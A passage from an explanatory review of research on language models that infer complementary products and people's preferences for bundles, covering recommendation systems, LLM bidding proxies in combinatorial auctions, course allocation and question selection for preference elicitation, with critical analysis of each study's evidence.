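Two additions improved the method. The first was to train GPT-2 on the same lists in shuffled order before training it on the ranked versions. With fewer than 5,000 training lists, GPT-2 tended to memorise them, and one wrong item tended to cause another because the model relied on what it had just written. Shuffling provided more examples and made the model rely more on the camera and less on the previous item. The second addition was a reason for each item, such as that memory cards store the photos a camera takes. A larger model wrote these reasons, and GPT-2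 learned to write them along with its lists.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 702 product types that were not in its training data. An answer counted as correct if it was among the ten types customers most often bought with the product. The score is the average over five answers.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Large GPT-2 without its original training on general text | 0.8% |
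| GPT-3 with five examples | 7.8% |
| Product types with the most similar names | 12.2% |
| Partners of the most similar known product types | 23.5% |
| Large GPT-2, ranked lists only | 23.9% |
| The same, with reasons | 26.4% |
| The same, with shuffled lists | 33.3% |
| The same, with both | 33.7% |

Some of the drop from 23.9 to 0.8 percent must reflect useful knowledge that GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text. But a model without that training also has to learn English from a few thousand short lists, and about a third of its answers were not on the list of valid product types. The fourth row gives a stronger reason for caution, because a method that only finds familiar products with similar names and copies their partners did almost as well as GPT-2 trained on ranked lists.

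GPT-3's result also needs explaining, since it was a much larger model and good enough to supply some of the reasons. The result probably has more to do with the answer key than with GPT-3. The key is based on purchases, so a sensible partner counts as wrong if ten other product types sold more often alongside the product. GPT-3 had seen only five examples of what Amazon's customers buy together, and the researchers had to replace many of its answers with the nearest valid product type. Three people checked 100 of the lists in the key and judged about 96 percent of the entries to be good complements, so the key contains few bad pairs. But the check didn't measure how many good pairs are missing, and any model that proposes a missing pair is marked wrong.

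### ECCR: what "coherent" meant

A pairing of product types can still produce a useless recommendation. P-Companion, for example, suggested a screen protector made for a tablet to someone buying a phone. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *ECCR*, a project by Amazon and Rutgers University, tried to prevent such mistakes by recommending only "coherent" complements. They defined the term by a rule:

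coherent = bought together AND (compatible OR alike in an important attribute).

The researchers built their examples from this rule. They took "bought together" from purchase records, after removing pairs that shoppers had also viewed as alternatives. They took "compatible" from an earlier Amazon model that predicts whether two electronic products work together, but this information was available only for phones. For the last condition, product experts chose about ten important attributes for each type of product, such as brand and colour, and the two items had to match on at least one. Coffee and a coffee maker from the same brand would pass if customers also bought them together.

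ChatGPT then wrote short explanations for a sample of the coherent pairs, following two examples the researchers had written by hand. The researchers then trained a small language model, T5-Small, on four tasks at once. It had to pick a product's coherent partner from 21 candidates, explain a pairing, say whether two products were complements, and say whether they were substitutes. The substitutes task mattered most. Without it, the share of cases in which the right partner was among the model's top five answers fell from 66 to 47 percent.

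Recommendations could pass the method's own rule without being good, so Li and colleagues also asked product experts to judge samples of around 200 pairs. The experts imagined that they were customers who had already decided to buy the first item, and judged whether the second was a great match for it.

| | P-Companion | Examples built from the rule | ECCR | Gain over P-Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
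| Phones | 63.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 25% |
| Coffee | 31.0% | 35.5% | 38.0% | 23% |
| Handbags | 42.0% | 56.5% | 62.5% | 49% |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 48 percent, is the relative increase for handbags, from 42.0 to 62.5 percent of recommendations. For coffee, the experts still rejected more than six in ten recommendations. If each figure in the table is based on 200 pairs, the seven-point gain for coffee could be due to chance, but the gains for phones and handbags are too large for that.

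A good match also means something different for each product. A phone case has to fit the phone. An umbrella matches a handbag because they share a brand and pattern, though each works alone. The largest gain therefore came from products whose "coherent" pairs are least like a pair of shoes. The attribute rule could fail altogether. It accepted a bag of coffee and a tub of chocolate protein powder, which customers had bought together, because each weighed two pounds. The trained model and the experts both rejected that pair.

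The researchers suggest that the model improved on its training examples because of what it had already learned from general text. That may be part of the reason, but the version behind these results received each product as a string of 17 new symbols instead of a name. The symbols encoded information from product text and customer behaviour, and had no meaning to T5-Small before training. A version that read the names found the right partner less often for all three types of product. ECCR is therefore good evidence that a language model can be trained to recommend well-matched products, but weaker evidence about what such a model knows beforehand.

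### COSMO: purchases with reasons attached

Amazon has also used language-model guesses on a much larger scale. *COSMO* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates commonsense knowledge about products and supplies it to the company's other software. The system grew out of *FolkScope* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a project in which some of the same researchers had a language model write possible intentions behind purchases and had people check them.

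According to ZenML's *Building a Commonsense Knowledge Graph for E-commerce Product Recommendations*, a secondary account, COSMO gives a language model records of what customers did and asks for hypotheses about the relationships involved. Human annotators and trained filters remove the bad ones, and the rest go into a network of facts that recommendation models can use. These hypotheses can help with a new customer, but they begin as explanations of behaviour Amazon has already observed.

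Accounts of COSMO's results differ. ZenML reports an improvement of up to 60 percent in recommendations, while ZonGuru's *What is Amazon COSMO*, a page from a company that sells software to Amazon merchants, reports a 60 percent improvement in the relevance of search results. The page also reports that sales rose by 0.7 percent in an experiment on a tenth of Amazon's US traffic. That would be a great deal of money at Amazon's size. But search results can improve in many ways that raise sales, so the figure doesn't measure how often COSMO is right about which products belong together.

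### Finding complements in a large catalogue

The TREC test of 2025 came closer to that question. Participants received an Amazon product and had to return its ten best complements, its ten best substitutes, and a longer list of related products, each labelled. NIST's assessors reviewed 7,634 product pairs. They found 54.2 percent irrelevant, could not assess 15.1 percent, and judged the remaining 30.7 percent related.

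Only one team entered, and all five versions of its system were better at finding substitutes than complements. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that complements appear to be inherently harder to find. Their explanation is plausible, although with only one team it is difficult to tell whether the problem lies in the task or in that team's system. Searching for text similar to a television's description will find other televisions, but it is less likely to find a console, because the two descriptions have little in common. The CCGen results fit this explanation, since choosing the product types with the most similar names found few of the complements.

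Recognising a complement may be much easier than finding one. When Yamasaki and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini two products at a time, it was nearly as accurate on complements (0.797) as on substitutes (0.816). But no shop can afford to ask a language model about every pair in a catalogue the size of the TREC product collection, which has 1.8 million items. A cheaper method has to choose the pairs first, and the model won't be asked about any complement that method misses.

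### Imagining how people use a product

People may find complementary products by picturing a situation. Someone with a new camera imagines taking photographs on a family trip, then thinks of the memory card and tripod they'll need. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can come up with such situations. They gave GPT-4o-mini the names of 300 categories of household and kitchen goods from ASKUL and asked for as many uses of each as possible. It produced 2,925 scenarios, about ten per category.

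Fifteen students and staff judged the results, with three people judging each scenario. All three found the scenario plausible in 82.9 percent of cases, and at least two rejected it in 3.0 percent, or 89 scenarios. The judges only had to mark the scenarios they considered unlikely, so a careless judge would have passed everything, and the true share of plausible scenarios may be somewhat lower. The researchers sorted the 89 rejected scenarios by hand.

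| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improper use | 35 | Draining food on kitchen duckboards and mats |
| Not a use of the item | 21 | Taking a guinea pig to the vet, for pet food |
| A poor choice of item | 15 | Storing documents in a plastic shopping bag |
| Indirect or vague use | 10 | A pot lid, for cooking large quantities |
| Unrealistic situation | 8 | Hosting a hair-removal event at home |

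One category, kitchen paper holders, accounted for seven of the failures. GPT-4o-mini had often described what people do with the paper, such as wiping up spills, instead of what they do with the holder. The two products are clearly complements, but the model confused them because their names overlap. A system that then searched for products needed to wipe up spills would be unlikely to identify kitchen paper as what the holder needs.

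The weaker scenarios tended to come late in the list, as the model ran out of obvious uses. Keeping only the first five for each category reduced the failures from 89 to 28. Unusual but real uses are likely to come late as well, so this filter probably removes some of them, but the study did not measure how many.

The judges also differed widely, with one marking 2.4 percent of scenarios as implausible and another 21.5 percent. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in strictness, but some may reflect how differently people live, even among students and staff at one Japanese university. Hagiri and colleagues have not yet tested the second step, from a scenario to the items it requires. If it works, it could reveal more about preference structure than a list of pairs does, because a tripod adds a lot to a camera for someone who takes group photographs and very little for someone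 who doesn't.

### Whose phone, and which half

None of these tests measures how much a pair is worth to anyone. The label "complement" gives the sign of the double difference from the shoe example, but not its size. *Complementary Recommendation in E-commerce* (Li and Du, 2024), a survey of 34 studies, covers work on how strongly different products depend on each other and on pairs that act as both complements and substitutes. A strength for each pair is better than a yes or no, but it is still an average over people unless the system also learns about the person, and it isn't necessarily in dollars.

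Suppose a shop offers a phone case for $15. The case might be worth $30 to someone who often drops her phone. Her brother has the same phone but likes it bare and would not take a case even for free. A second case is worth perhaps $2 to their mother, because it would only substitute for the one she already has. A friend without a phone has no use for the case. A language model that relied only on the association between cases and phones would treat all four people alike.

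What a person already owns is especially hard to guess because it isn't a matter of common sense. A shop may know that a customer bought a phone there last week, but not that she received a case as a gift or bought one elsewhere. The experts who judged ECCR's recommendations assumed that the customer was about to buy the first item, so they did not have to consider whether she already had the second.

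A shop can tolerate such mistakes because a customer who doesn't need a case will scroll past it, but a program that spends someone's money can tolerate fewer. It should pay at most v({phone, case}) − v({phone}) for the case if the user has the phone, and at most v({case}) if she does not. The program needs to know what she owns to choose between these amounts, and it needs her values in dollars to calculate either one.

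## Valuing bundles on behalf of bidders and students

A program that buys a phone case for someone can ask whether they have a phone. Bidding for them in an auction of several goods is harder, because the value of each item depends on which others they go on to win. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles, so someone who needs a pair of shoes can offer $80 for the pair and nothing for a single shoe.

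As with supermarket baskets, the difficulty is the number of bundles. Six items form 63, and hardly anyone would want to price them all. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, could supply most of the prices. Unlike the robots and shopping systems described so far, its system estimates v(S), the willingness to pay for any bundle S, so it can represent complements and substitutes of any strength.

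### The XOR bid

In this design the bidders never deal with the auctioneer. Each has a proxy, a program that asks her questions and bids for her. The proxy submits an XOR bid (short for "exclusive or"), which is a list of bundles with a value for each, on the understanding that she will pay for only one of them. The value of any bundle b is that of the best listed bundle inside it:

v(b) = max { v(b′) : b′ is on the list and b′ ⊆ b }.

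The symbol ⊆ means that every item in b′ is also in b.

Hypothesis B from the shoe shop, under which a single shoe is worthless, needs only one entry, {L, R} at $80. A left shoe alone contains no listed bundle, so its value is zero. Hypothesis A needs three entries: {L} at $40, {R} at $40 and {L, R} at $80. If the bidder leaves out the third, the formula values the pair at $40, because the most valuable listed bundle it contains is a single shoe. An XOR bid therefore treats items as substitutes unless someone lists them together.

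XOR bids can represent any preferences in which an extra item never makes a bundle worse, a condition economists call free disposal. For example, they can represent a case where three parts are useless unless the bidder has them all, which the grocery model of Ruiz and colleagues could not. However, a new combination may need its own entry.

### A proxy that learns by asking

The auction runs in rounds. The auctioneer collects the current XOR bids and finds the division of the goods with the highest total value. Each bidder's price for each bundle is the value in her own bid. The proxies then check whether their bidders accept their assigned bundles at those prices. If a bidder objects, her proxy revises the bid and a new round begins.

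These prices make it easy to find bundles that a bid undervalues. If a bid leaves out a pair of shoes worth $80 to the bidder, the price of the pair is zero and she will point to it as a bargain. Bundles that a bid overvalues are harder to find because they cost more than she would pay, so she has no reason to mention them unless the auctioneer assigns her one.

The classical proxy, which Huang and colleagues use as their benchmark, starts with an empty bid and no assumptions about the person. It first makes a demand query, showing her a bundle and a set of prices and asking whether she would rather have something else. If she names another bundle, the proxy makes a value query, asking what that bundle is worth to her. It then removes one item at a time and asks again, permanently dropping any item whose removal leaves the value unchanged.

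Suppose a bidder names a left shoe, a right shoe and a hat she doesn't care about, and the three together are worth $80 to her. Without the left shoe, the rest is worth nothing, so the proxy keeps it, and it keeps the right shoe for the same reason. Without the hat, the value is still $80, so the proxy drops the hat and lists {L, R} at $80. By asking about a single shoe, a test that shops rarely run, the proxy has reached hypothesis B without a prior.

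The method is exact but slow. For n items, a person whose bid needs k entries may have to answer k demand queries and k × n value queries. With six items and a different value for every bundle, the limit is 63 + 378 = 441 questions.

### Filling in values for bundles nobody has asked about

Huang and colleagues built three main versions of a language-model proxy, each adding to the one before. In the simplest, GPT-4o-mini chooses the next query, but the bid contains only values that the person has given. In the second, GPT-4o-mini also estimates the value of every bundle that the person has not priced, and the proxy adds these estimates to the bid. It does this at scheduled rounds, beginning with the first, when the person has not yet answered anything. The first estimates are therefore a language-model prior covering every bundle in the auction.

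In the third version, GPT-4o-mini first writes the bidder one question in ordinary language. In an auction of jams, one bidder replied that they would pay at most $10 for a single jar and $17 for a sugar-free raspberry spread and a strawberry jam together. If each jar is worth the full $10, this one answer gives the values of three bundles and shows that the two jams are substitutes.

The proxy multiplies every guess by 0.75 before bidding. A guess that is too high could make the person overpay, or put a bundle she would have liked out of her reach. The discount protects her as long as the guess is at most a third above her real value, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

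Because the discount applies to guesses but not to values that the person has stated, it can turn weak complements, and even unrelated items, into substitutes. The researchers do not discuss this side effect. Suppose she has told the proxy that a tablet is worth $600 to her and a stylus $120, and GPT-4o-mini guesses, correctly, that the pair is worth $720. The proxy cuts the guess to $540. This is less than the tablet alone, so the XOR formula values the pair at $600 and the stylus adds nothing. The guess for the pair would have to exceed $800 to have any effect. Extreme complements such as a pair of shoes remain complements, because a guess of $80 for the pair becomes $60 and each shoe alone is worth zero.

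The experiment had three kinds of auction (electronics, preserves, and scooters and bikes), each with six items. The bidders took part in nine groups of three. Efficiency is the total value of the bundles the bidders received, as a share of the highest total that any division of the items could have achieved.

| Proxy | Values for bundles nobody has asked about | Interactions needed for 75% efficiency |
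|---|---|---|
| Classical | Best listed bundle inside | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini chooses the queries | Best listed bundle inside | About 10 |
| The same, with guesses | GPT-4o-mini's estimate × 0.75 | 4 |
| The same, with guesses and one open question | GPT-4o-mini's estimate × 0.75 | 2 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative. Letting GPT-4o-mini choose the queries made almost no difference, but letting it guess the missing values cut the number of interactions by more than half. The paper's headline claim of "five times fewer queries" compares the first row with the last. Reaching 75 percent still leaves a quarter of the possible value unachieved.

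### A guess that fades

A wrong guess that stayed in the bid forever would prevent the auction from reaching the best outcome. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a hybrid. For ten rounds it works like the proxy with guesses and an open question. It then switches to the classical procedure and multiplies the remaining guesses by 0.95 each round. A bundle that GPT-4o-mini values at $100 enters the bid at $75, then falls to about $45 after ten rounds of these reductions and about $27 after twenty.

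Here the guesses fade on a fixed schedule, regardless of their accuracy, whereas Bayes' rule would reduce a prior's influence only as evidence against it came in. Still, there is good reason to let them fade towards zero. A bidder may not notice that a bundle is overvalued, but will object once its value in the bid drops below its real value, because the bundle then looks like a bargain.

The hybrid approximated each bidder's values sooner than the classical proxy, and its auctions also eventually reached the best possible outcome. However, the classical proxy learned a person's exact values about ten interactions sooner. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini sometimes wasting queries, and to open questions helping more with rough estimates than with exact values. They chose both settings during development, and picked ten rounds because the gains in the first experiment had visibly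 levelled off by then, so new auctions might need different numbers.

### What the proxy knows about its bidder

These results would mean little if the proxy had already read a description of the bidder's tastes, and one passage suggests it might have. Huang and colleagues write that the proxies use the description of the auction, which they define as covering its goods and its people. Their example introduces Carlos, who "only likes red fruit and has a budget of $7".

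The prompts in the appendix indicate otherwise. They label the scenario and the person's preferences separately. The prompts that simulate a bidder include both, while the proxy's prompts include only the scenario and the conversation so far. So the proxy in the electronics auction was apparently given the list of gadgets for sale, but had to ask or guess who wanted them.

### Bidders written by the model that guesses

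A subtler problem is that GPT-4o-mini also wrote the descriptions of all 27 bidders. It began each one with a reason for shopping and some tastes, revised the text for consistency, attached dollar values to a few bundles, and added rules for valuing the rest, including complements and substitutes. It then read the finished description and priced every bundle. The researchers treated those prices as the bidders' true values when measuring efficiency.

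GPT-4o-mini both generates the simulated bidders and guesses their values. If its output reflects an assumption that people will pay roughly the shop price for an iPad, that assumption will affect both steps. In the description of one bidder, Cecilia, her values even follow "market rates". The first-round guesses could therefore be accurate about the simulated bidders without being accurate about people.

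The researchers had a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, price bundles from the same descriptions, and its prices were close to GPT-4o-mini's. This shows that the descriptions are clear enough for two models to interpret similarly. It doesn't test whether the descriptions resemble real people, or whether the proxy would guess as well for bidders written by another source. In a further check, values rose steadily as the researchers added items to a bundle and fell as they removed them, but Hypothesis A, which values a lone left shoe at $40, would also pass this check.

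The simulated bidders are also unusually easy to question because they answer every value and demand query from one stored list, whereas real people's dollar values may depend on how a question is asked. Huang and colleagues propose experiments with human bidders as future work, and they do not consider bidders who lie to their proxies.

Some of the findings may hold up better than others. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2026) compares the bids of five language models with people's bids in published experiments. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, while most of the models that erred bid less than it was worth. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash preserved important parts of the order in which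 people find auction formats difficult. For example, they made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do.

By analogy, the ranking of the four proxies may be more reliable than the 75 percent figure. The analogy is loose because Shah and colleagues told each bidder what the item was worth, and so did not test whether a model can invent realistic values for bundles. Also, Llama 3 8B, the one small model in their main comparison, ranked the formats in the opposite order to people.

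### Cecilia's tablet and stylus

Cecilia makes digital art and wants an Apple Pencil Pro, a stylus for drawing on an iPad. The other items in her auction are an older stylus, two iPads and two sets of headphones. According to her description, she would pay "about 20% to 30%" more for an iPad that goes with the stylus, but her dollar values do not include this premium.

| Bundle | Value of the bundle | Sum of the separate values | Difference |
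|---|---|---|---|
| iPad Air and Pencil Pro | $720 | $600 + $120 = $720 | $0 |
| Ninth-generation iPad and Pencil Pro | $470 | $350 + $120 = $470 | $0 |
| iPad Air and second-generation Pencil | $612 | $600 + $80 = $680 | −$68 |

The first two values come from her description. A 20 to 30 percent premium on the whole first bundle would make it worth $864 to $936, and even a premium on the stylus alone would make it worth $744 to $756. The description could still be consistent if $600 is what the iPad Air is worth to her once she has the stylus, since the text never prices an iPad by itself. The iPad alone would then be worth less, and the two would be complements.

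But GPT-4o-mini priced the third bundle as if the tablet and stylus were substitutes, although Cecilia's description treats them as complements. It took $600 as the "baseline" for the iPad Air and estimated $80 for the older stylus, down from $120 because it is not the Pro. Then it took 10 percent off the total for the same reason. Of this second discount of $68, $60 comes off the tablet, so adding the $80 stylus to a $600 iPad raises the bundle's value by only $12.

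The values also don't reflect which devices work together. Of the four possible pairs of iPad and stylus in this auction, only the iPad Air and the Pencil Pro are compatible. A real digital artist would value only that pair at much more than its two devices separately. In her description, the $470 bundle is a useful alternative, even though its devices are incompatible.

Cecilia is one of 27 bidders, and her numbers may be unrepresentative. But Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the simulated bidders valued any bundle at more than the sum of its parts. They also did not test a proxy that adds up shop prices, which would have been exactly right about Cecilia's first two bundles. The success of the GPT-4o-mini proxy could therefore come largely from estimating what single items are worth, so it is weak evidence that the model can estimate how the value of one item depends on another.

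### Course allocation

Students choosing courses have the same kind of preferences as bidders, since two courses may support each other or cover the same ground. Popular courses can fill up, and the Wharton School and Columbia Business School assign places with a system called Course Match. Students enter a value for each course and can raise or lower the value of a pair. In a laboratory experiment by the economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler, students made limited use of these options and sometimes made outright errors. So preferences about combinations can go unrecorded even when a form has a place for them.

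Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, let the student describe her preferences in writing as well. She might explain that two courses complement each other, or that she needs one of two similar courses but not both. A language model reads her text and answers about 300 questions for her about which of two bundles of courses she would prefer. These answers refine a neural network already trained on her form entries to estimate how much she values each bundle. The system gives her the available bundle with the highest estimated value.

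The students were simulated here too. A numerical simulator set each student's values, including which groups of courses were complements or substitutes, and reproduced the frequency and severity of the mistakes that Budish and Kessler had observed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, turned the values into a first-person description without numbers. In a separate step, the same model used that description to answer the comparisons. This is less circular than the auction experiment because the true values come from the simulator, not the language model. Using ChatGPT for one or both steps gave similar results.

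The courses, however, had numbers instead of names. A language model may have learned that econometrics builds on statistics, but it cannot tell whether Course 12 goes with Course 19 unless the student explains it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply preference structure that somebody has described, not whether its prior can supply what the student leaves out.

On average, students received bundles worth 19.3 percent more to them than the ones they would have received from their form entries alone. They preferred the new bundle in 74 percent of cases. An earlier system, which asked students themselves to make 20 comparisons each, raised the average value by 14.2 percent in the same simulation. Every course had unlimited seats, so these figures measure how well each system learned students' preferences, not how it would perform when students compete for places.

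Part of the gain comes from the poor quality of the forms. When the researchers halved the settings that govern students' mistakes, the average gain fell to 3.9 percent, which was not statistically significant.

The saving in effort is also debatable. The sample description in the paper is more than 400 words long and names every course on offer, as well as groups of courses that clash or fit together. Some students would rather answer 20 simple questions. Soumalias and colleagues also tried shorter descriptions.

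| Length of description | Comparisons answered correctly | Average gain | Students better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.3% | 19.3% | 74% |
| About 180 words | 71.7% | 10.4% | 58% |
| About 80 words | 68.0% | 6.5%, not significant | 52% |

The 80-word sample ranks courses by priority and mentions no combinations, which is probably how many real students would write. Because the courses were identified only by number, the model had no way to infer preferences about combinations. Course names might have made this possible, and including them would have directly tested whether background knowledge can supply preferences that students don't state.

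The model also needed a template to make good use of the complements and substitutes that students did describe. The template made it list those in each bundle before choosing, and without it accuracy fell to 59.6 percent and the gain to 3.3 percent. Even with the template, the model could choose correctly after contradicting itself. In an example that the researchers print as a correct answer, it lists Courses 12 and 22 as complements that help significantly, then as substitutes.

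### Is more than half right good enough?

About 28 percent of the model's answers were wrong. Soumalias and colleagues argue mathematically that the student's true values still give the lowest training loss (the penalty that the neural network learns to minimise) as long as the model is right more than half the time. If so, the network should learn those values given enough answers.

The proof depends on how the errors arise. Take any candidate set of values for the student, and let ℓ be its loss on a comparison when the recorded answer is correct. The proof uses a symmetric loss, meaning that the losses for the two possible answers always add up to the same constant K. The loss on the wrong answer is then K − ℓ. If the language model errs with probability η, the expected loss is

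(1 − η)ℓ + η(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + ηK.

When η is the same for every question and less than one half, errors shrink all the differences in loss by the same factor and add the same constant to every loss, so whichever candidate was best without errors is still the best.

The appendix assumes this kind of error, called uniform noise, on the grounds that each question has only two answers. That leaves only one way to get a question wrong, but some questions may still be easier to get wrong than others. If the model errs more than half the time on some questions, the factor 1 − 2η is negative for those questions, and training rewards the network for getting them wrong.

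A model whose errors lean towards typical preferences could get most comparisons between bundles right but miss those where a student's preferences are unusual. Suppose most students gain from taking statistics and econometrics together, but one student already knows half of both courses and would find the pair repetitive. If 20 of 100 comparisons depend on that pair, a model that assumes she is typical would get those 20 wrong and the other 80 right.

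Consider a symmetric loss that adds one point whenever a candidate set of values disagrees with a recorded answer. The typical student's values agree with every answer and score 0, while this student's own values score 20, so the network learns the typical values. If the same 80 percent accuracy came from independent errors, her own values would still score 20 on average, but the typical values would score 32, and the network would learn hers. More answers would help if the errors were independent, but here they only repeat the mistake, so the proposition does not protect a student whose preferences are unusual.

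The proposition's proof also does not cover the version the researchers ran. The proof applies only to a symmetric loss, meaning that the losses for the two answers add up to a constant. The training uses generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded answer and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss is symmetric at q = 1, where the sum is always 1. At the researchers' best setting, q = 0.3, the sum is about 1.25 when p is 0.5 and about 2.5 when p is 0.99. The loss was still useful in practice, with a gain of 19.3 percent compared with 8.3 percent for ordinary cross-entropy.

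In another experiment, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers independently and at a chosen rate, which gives a better idea of how much accuracy the system needs. The gain was 26.5 percent at 70 percent accuracy, 18.0 percent at 65, and 4.3 percent at 60. At 55 percent accuracy, students got bundles worth 14.2 percent less than if the system had used their forms alone. A guarantee about the lowest possible loss is of little use if training on a few hundred noisy answers doesn't get the network to that loss.

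These figures also suggest that a real model's errors are more harmful than independent ones. Llama was right 72.3 percent of the time, yet its gain of 19.3 percent was close to what the program achieved at 65 percent accuracy. The uncertainty ranges for Llama and for the program at 70 percent overlap slightly, so the difference could be chance. In one wrong answer that the researchers print, the model chose the bundle that came out ahead under more of the template's headings, without weighing how much each heading mattered. It would probably repeat that mistake on similar questions, so its errors could be systematic. An experiment with numbered courses cannot show whether its errors would also lean towards typical preferences.

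### Trials with people

These experiments don't show that either system works for human bidders or students. The closest human trial, reported by Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, concerns single items. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to describe which tasks they liked and disliked and to rank 50 tasks. A language model then used each description to score the tasks from 0 to 1. Each score was the model's estimate of the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between that task and a lottery offering their favourite task with probability p and their least favourite otherwise.

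The written descriptions contained details that a ranking could easily miss. One participant had no webcam or microphone set up, and another avoided anything about animals after an upsetting study. A few mentioned minimum pay, such as 50 cents for a short task, which comes close to a threshold preference. The rankings were also incomplete, because people tended to move their favourites to the top and leave most other tasks in their initial random order. MBA students ranking 31 companies for a semester-long project did much the same, even though they had days to decide.

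Two days later, 704 participants returned and chose among tasks that three allocation methods had picked for them. One method used their own rankings, another used the language model's scores, and the third used a single application that each person had made in the first session. In markets where people wanted different tasks, about 45 percent chose the task from their application, about 35 percent chose the one based on their rankings, and roughly a fifth chose the language model's. Where many people wanted the same tasks, the language model's share rose substantially, but people most often chose the task based on their own rankings.

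According to the paper's abstract, participants in crowded markets preferred the language model's matches "over simpler alternatives", but they did not prefer them to matches based on their own rankings. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because each source of preferences was paired with a different allocation method. Still, the trial shows that a paragraph from a real person can carry enough information for a model to make acceptable choices. Since each participant received only one task, the trial could not show whether people describe complements well or whether a model would interpret the descriptions correctly.

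People's skill at describing what they want may matter as much as the model's skill at interpreting it. In *Agentic Interactions*, participants wrote instructions for software agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results were at least as unequal as when people negotiated for themselves, and they varied systematically with who had written the instructions. If the same holds for bundles, a proxy that relies on descriptions will most help people who already know how to explain which items they need together.

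## Questions chosen from a language model's guesses

People who struggle to describe what they want may still be able to answer questions about it. A system can use a language model's guess about a person to choose which question to ask, rather than to replace the person's answer. If the guess is wrong, the person gets an unhelpful question rather than the wrong purchase. Peng and colleagues' robot asked for help when it was unsure, but it always made the same request. Later systems choose among many possible questions.

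Language models ask too few questions when they can choose how many to ask. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models up to five turns to find out how a simulated user wanted an answer explained. The models asked 1.42 questions on average, and in 29 percent of cases their personalised answer suited the user worse than a generic one did.

### Measuring what a question is worth

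Statisticians rate a question by its expected information gain, the amount by which they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty. For a question q with possible answers y about an unknown θ,

EIG(q) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, q).

H is entropy, the measure of spread that the robot used, given here in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An equivalent form that is easier to compute is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would still have if θ were known.

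Take the two shoe hypotheses, A (a single shoe is worth $40) and B (only pairs have value). A shop asks a customer whether she would pay $30 for a left shoe when no right shoe is available. Suppose customers give the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. An A customer then says yes with probability 0.95 and a B customer with probability 0.05. At even odds, yes and no are equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Mistakes account for 0.29 bits of that, since

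−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

The question is therefore worth about 0.71 bits of information. Asking whether she would pay $60 for the pair would provide none, because both hypotheses predict the same answer.

### OPEN: the model proposes and the mathematics picks

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built this calculation into a system called OPEN. Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions. An earlier method, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), prompted a language model to hold the conversation. OPEN uses the model only for the parts that need knowledge of the world and leaves the rest to a statistical procedure. The researchers tested OPEN on recommending news articles.

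1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. It ranks them by importance.
2. The system gives each feature a weight, unknown for now, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The higher GPT-4 ranks a feature, the wider its prior.
3. The system considers comparisons between two imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
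4. GPT-4 turns that comparison into a question in ordinary English, with an invented example of each article.
5. The person picks one, and the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It approximates the calculation with a crowd of imaginary readers, each with their own weights, and favours the readers who would have given the same answer.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores each article on the ten features and the system applies the weights.

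The Bradley–Terry formula calculates the chance that someone picks one article over another from the difference between their total weights. If the totals are 2 and 0.5, the first article has an 82 percent chance of being picked.

Every prior centres on zero, so GPT-4's ranking estimates how much readers are likely to differ over science, but not whether they like it. OPEN therefore starts with no assumption about the direction of each preference and uses the language model only to choose which features to ask about. This is a cautious use of the guesses, because if GPT-4 ranks a feature too low, OPEN is slower to ask about it but does not start from a false assumption about what the reader likes.

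OPEN cannot represent preference structure, although its questions combine two features at a time. Suppose it asked someone to choose between a left and a right shoe and a left shoe with a hat. If she picked the two shoes, OPEN would raise its estimate of the weight of a right shoe relative to a hat, and would then predict that she'd choose a lone right shoe over a hat.

Handa and colleagues tested the system on US participants recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then saw the headlines and opening lines of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles and chose one article from each pair. Between 39 and 48 people took part for each combination of methods for choosing questions and predicting choices. Predictions were best when OPEN was used for both. Given the same questions and answers, GPT-4 predicted people's choices less well than the statistical procedure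 did, and the comparisons GPT-4 chose were less useful than OPEN's. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, but still not as well as using OPEN for both steps. Participants' choices were much harder to predict when they saw the comparisons as lists of ones and zeros instead of in GPT-4's wording.

One participant complained that GPT-4 seemed to have "its own 'agenda'" when it asked the open-ended questions. The researchers read this as a sign that the model relied too heavily on its own assumptions about what people like.

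The scoring may exaggerate OPEN's advantage over GPT-4 as a predictor. It measures how far accuracy rises above its level before the first answer, and gives more weight to early gains. OPEN starts with weights centred on zero, so its initial accuracy should be low and easy to improve on. If GPT-4 started with a decent guess about which articles most people prefer, that accuracy didn't count towards its score. The study also didn't test OPEN without GPT-4's ranking, so it can't show whether the ranking helped. It dates from early 2024 and covers one model and one kind of choice, and newer models may ask better questions unaided.

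### MAPLE: starting from an instruction

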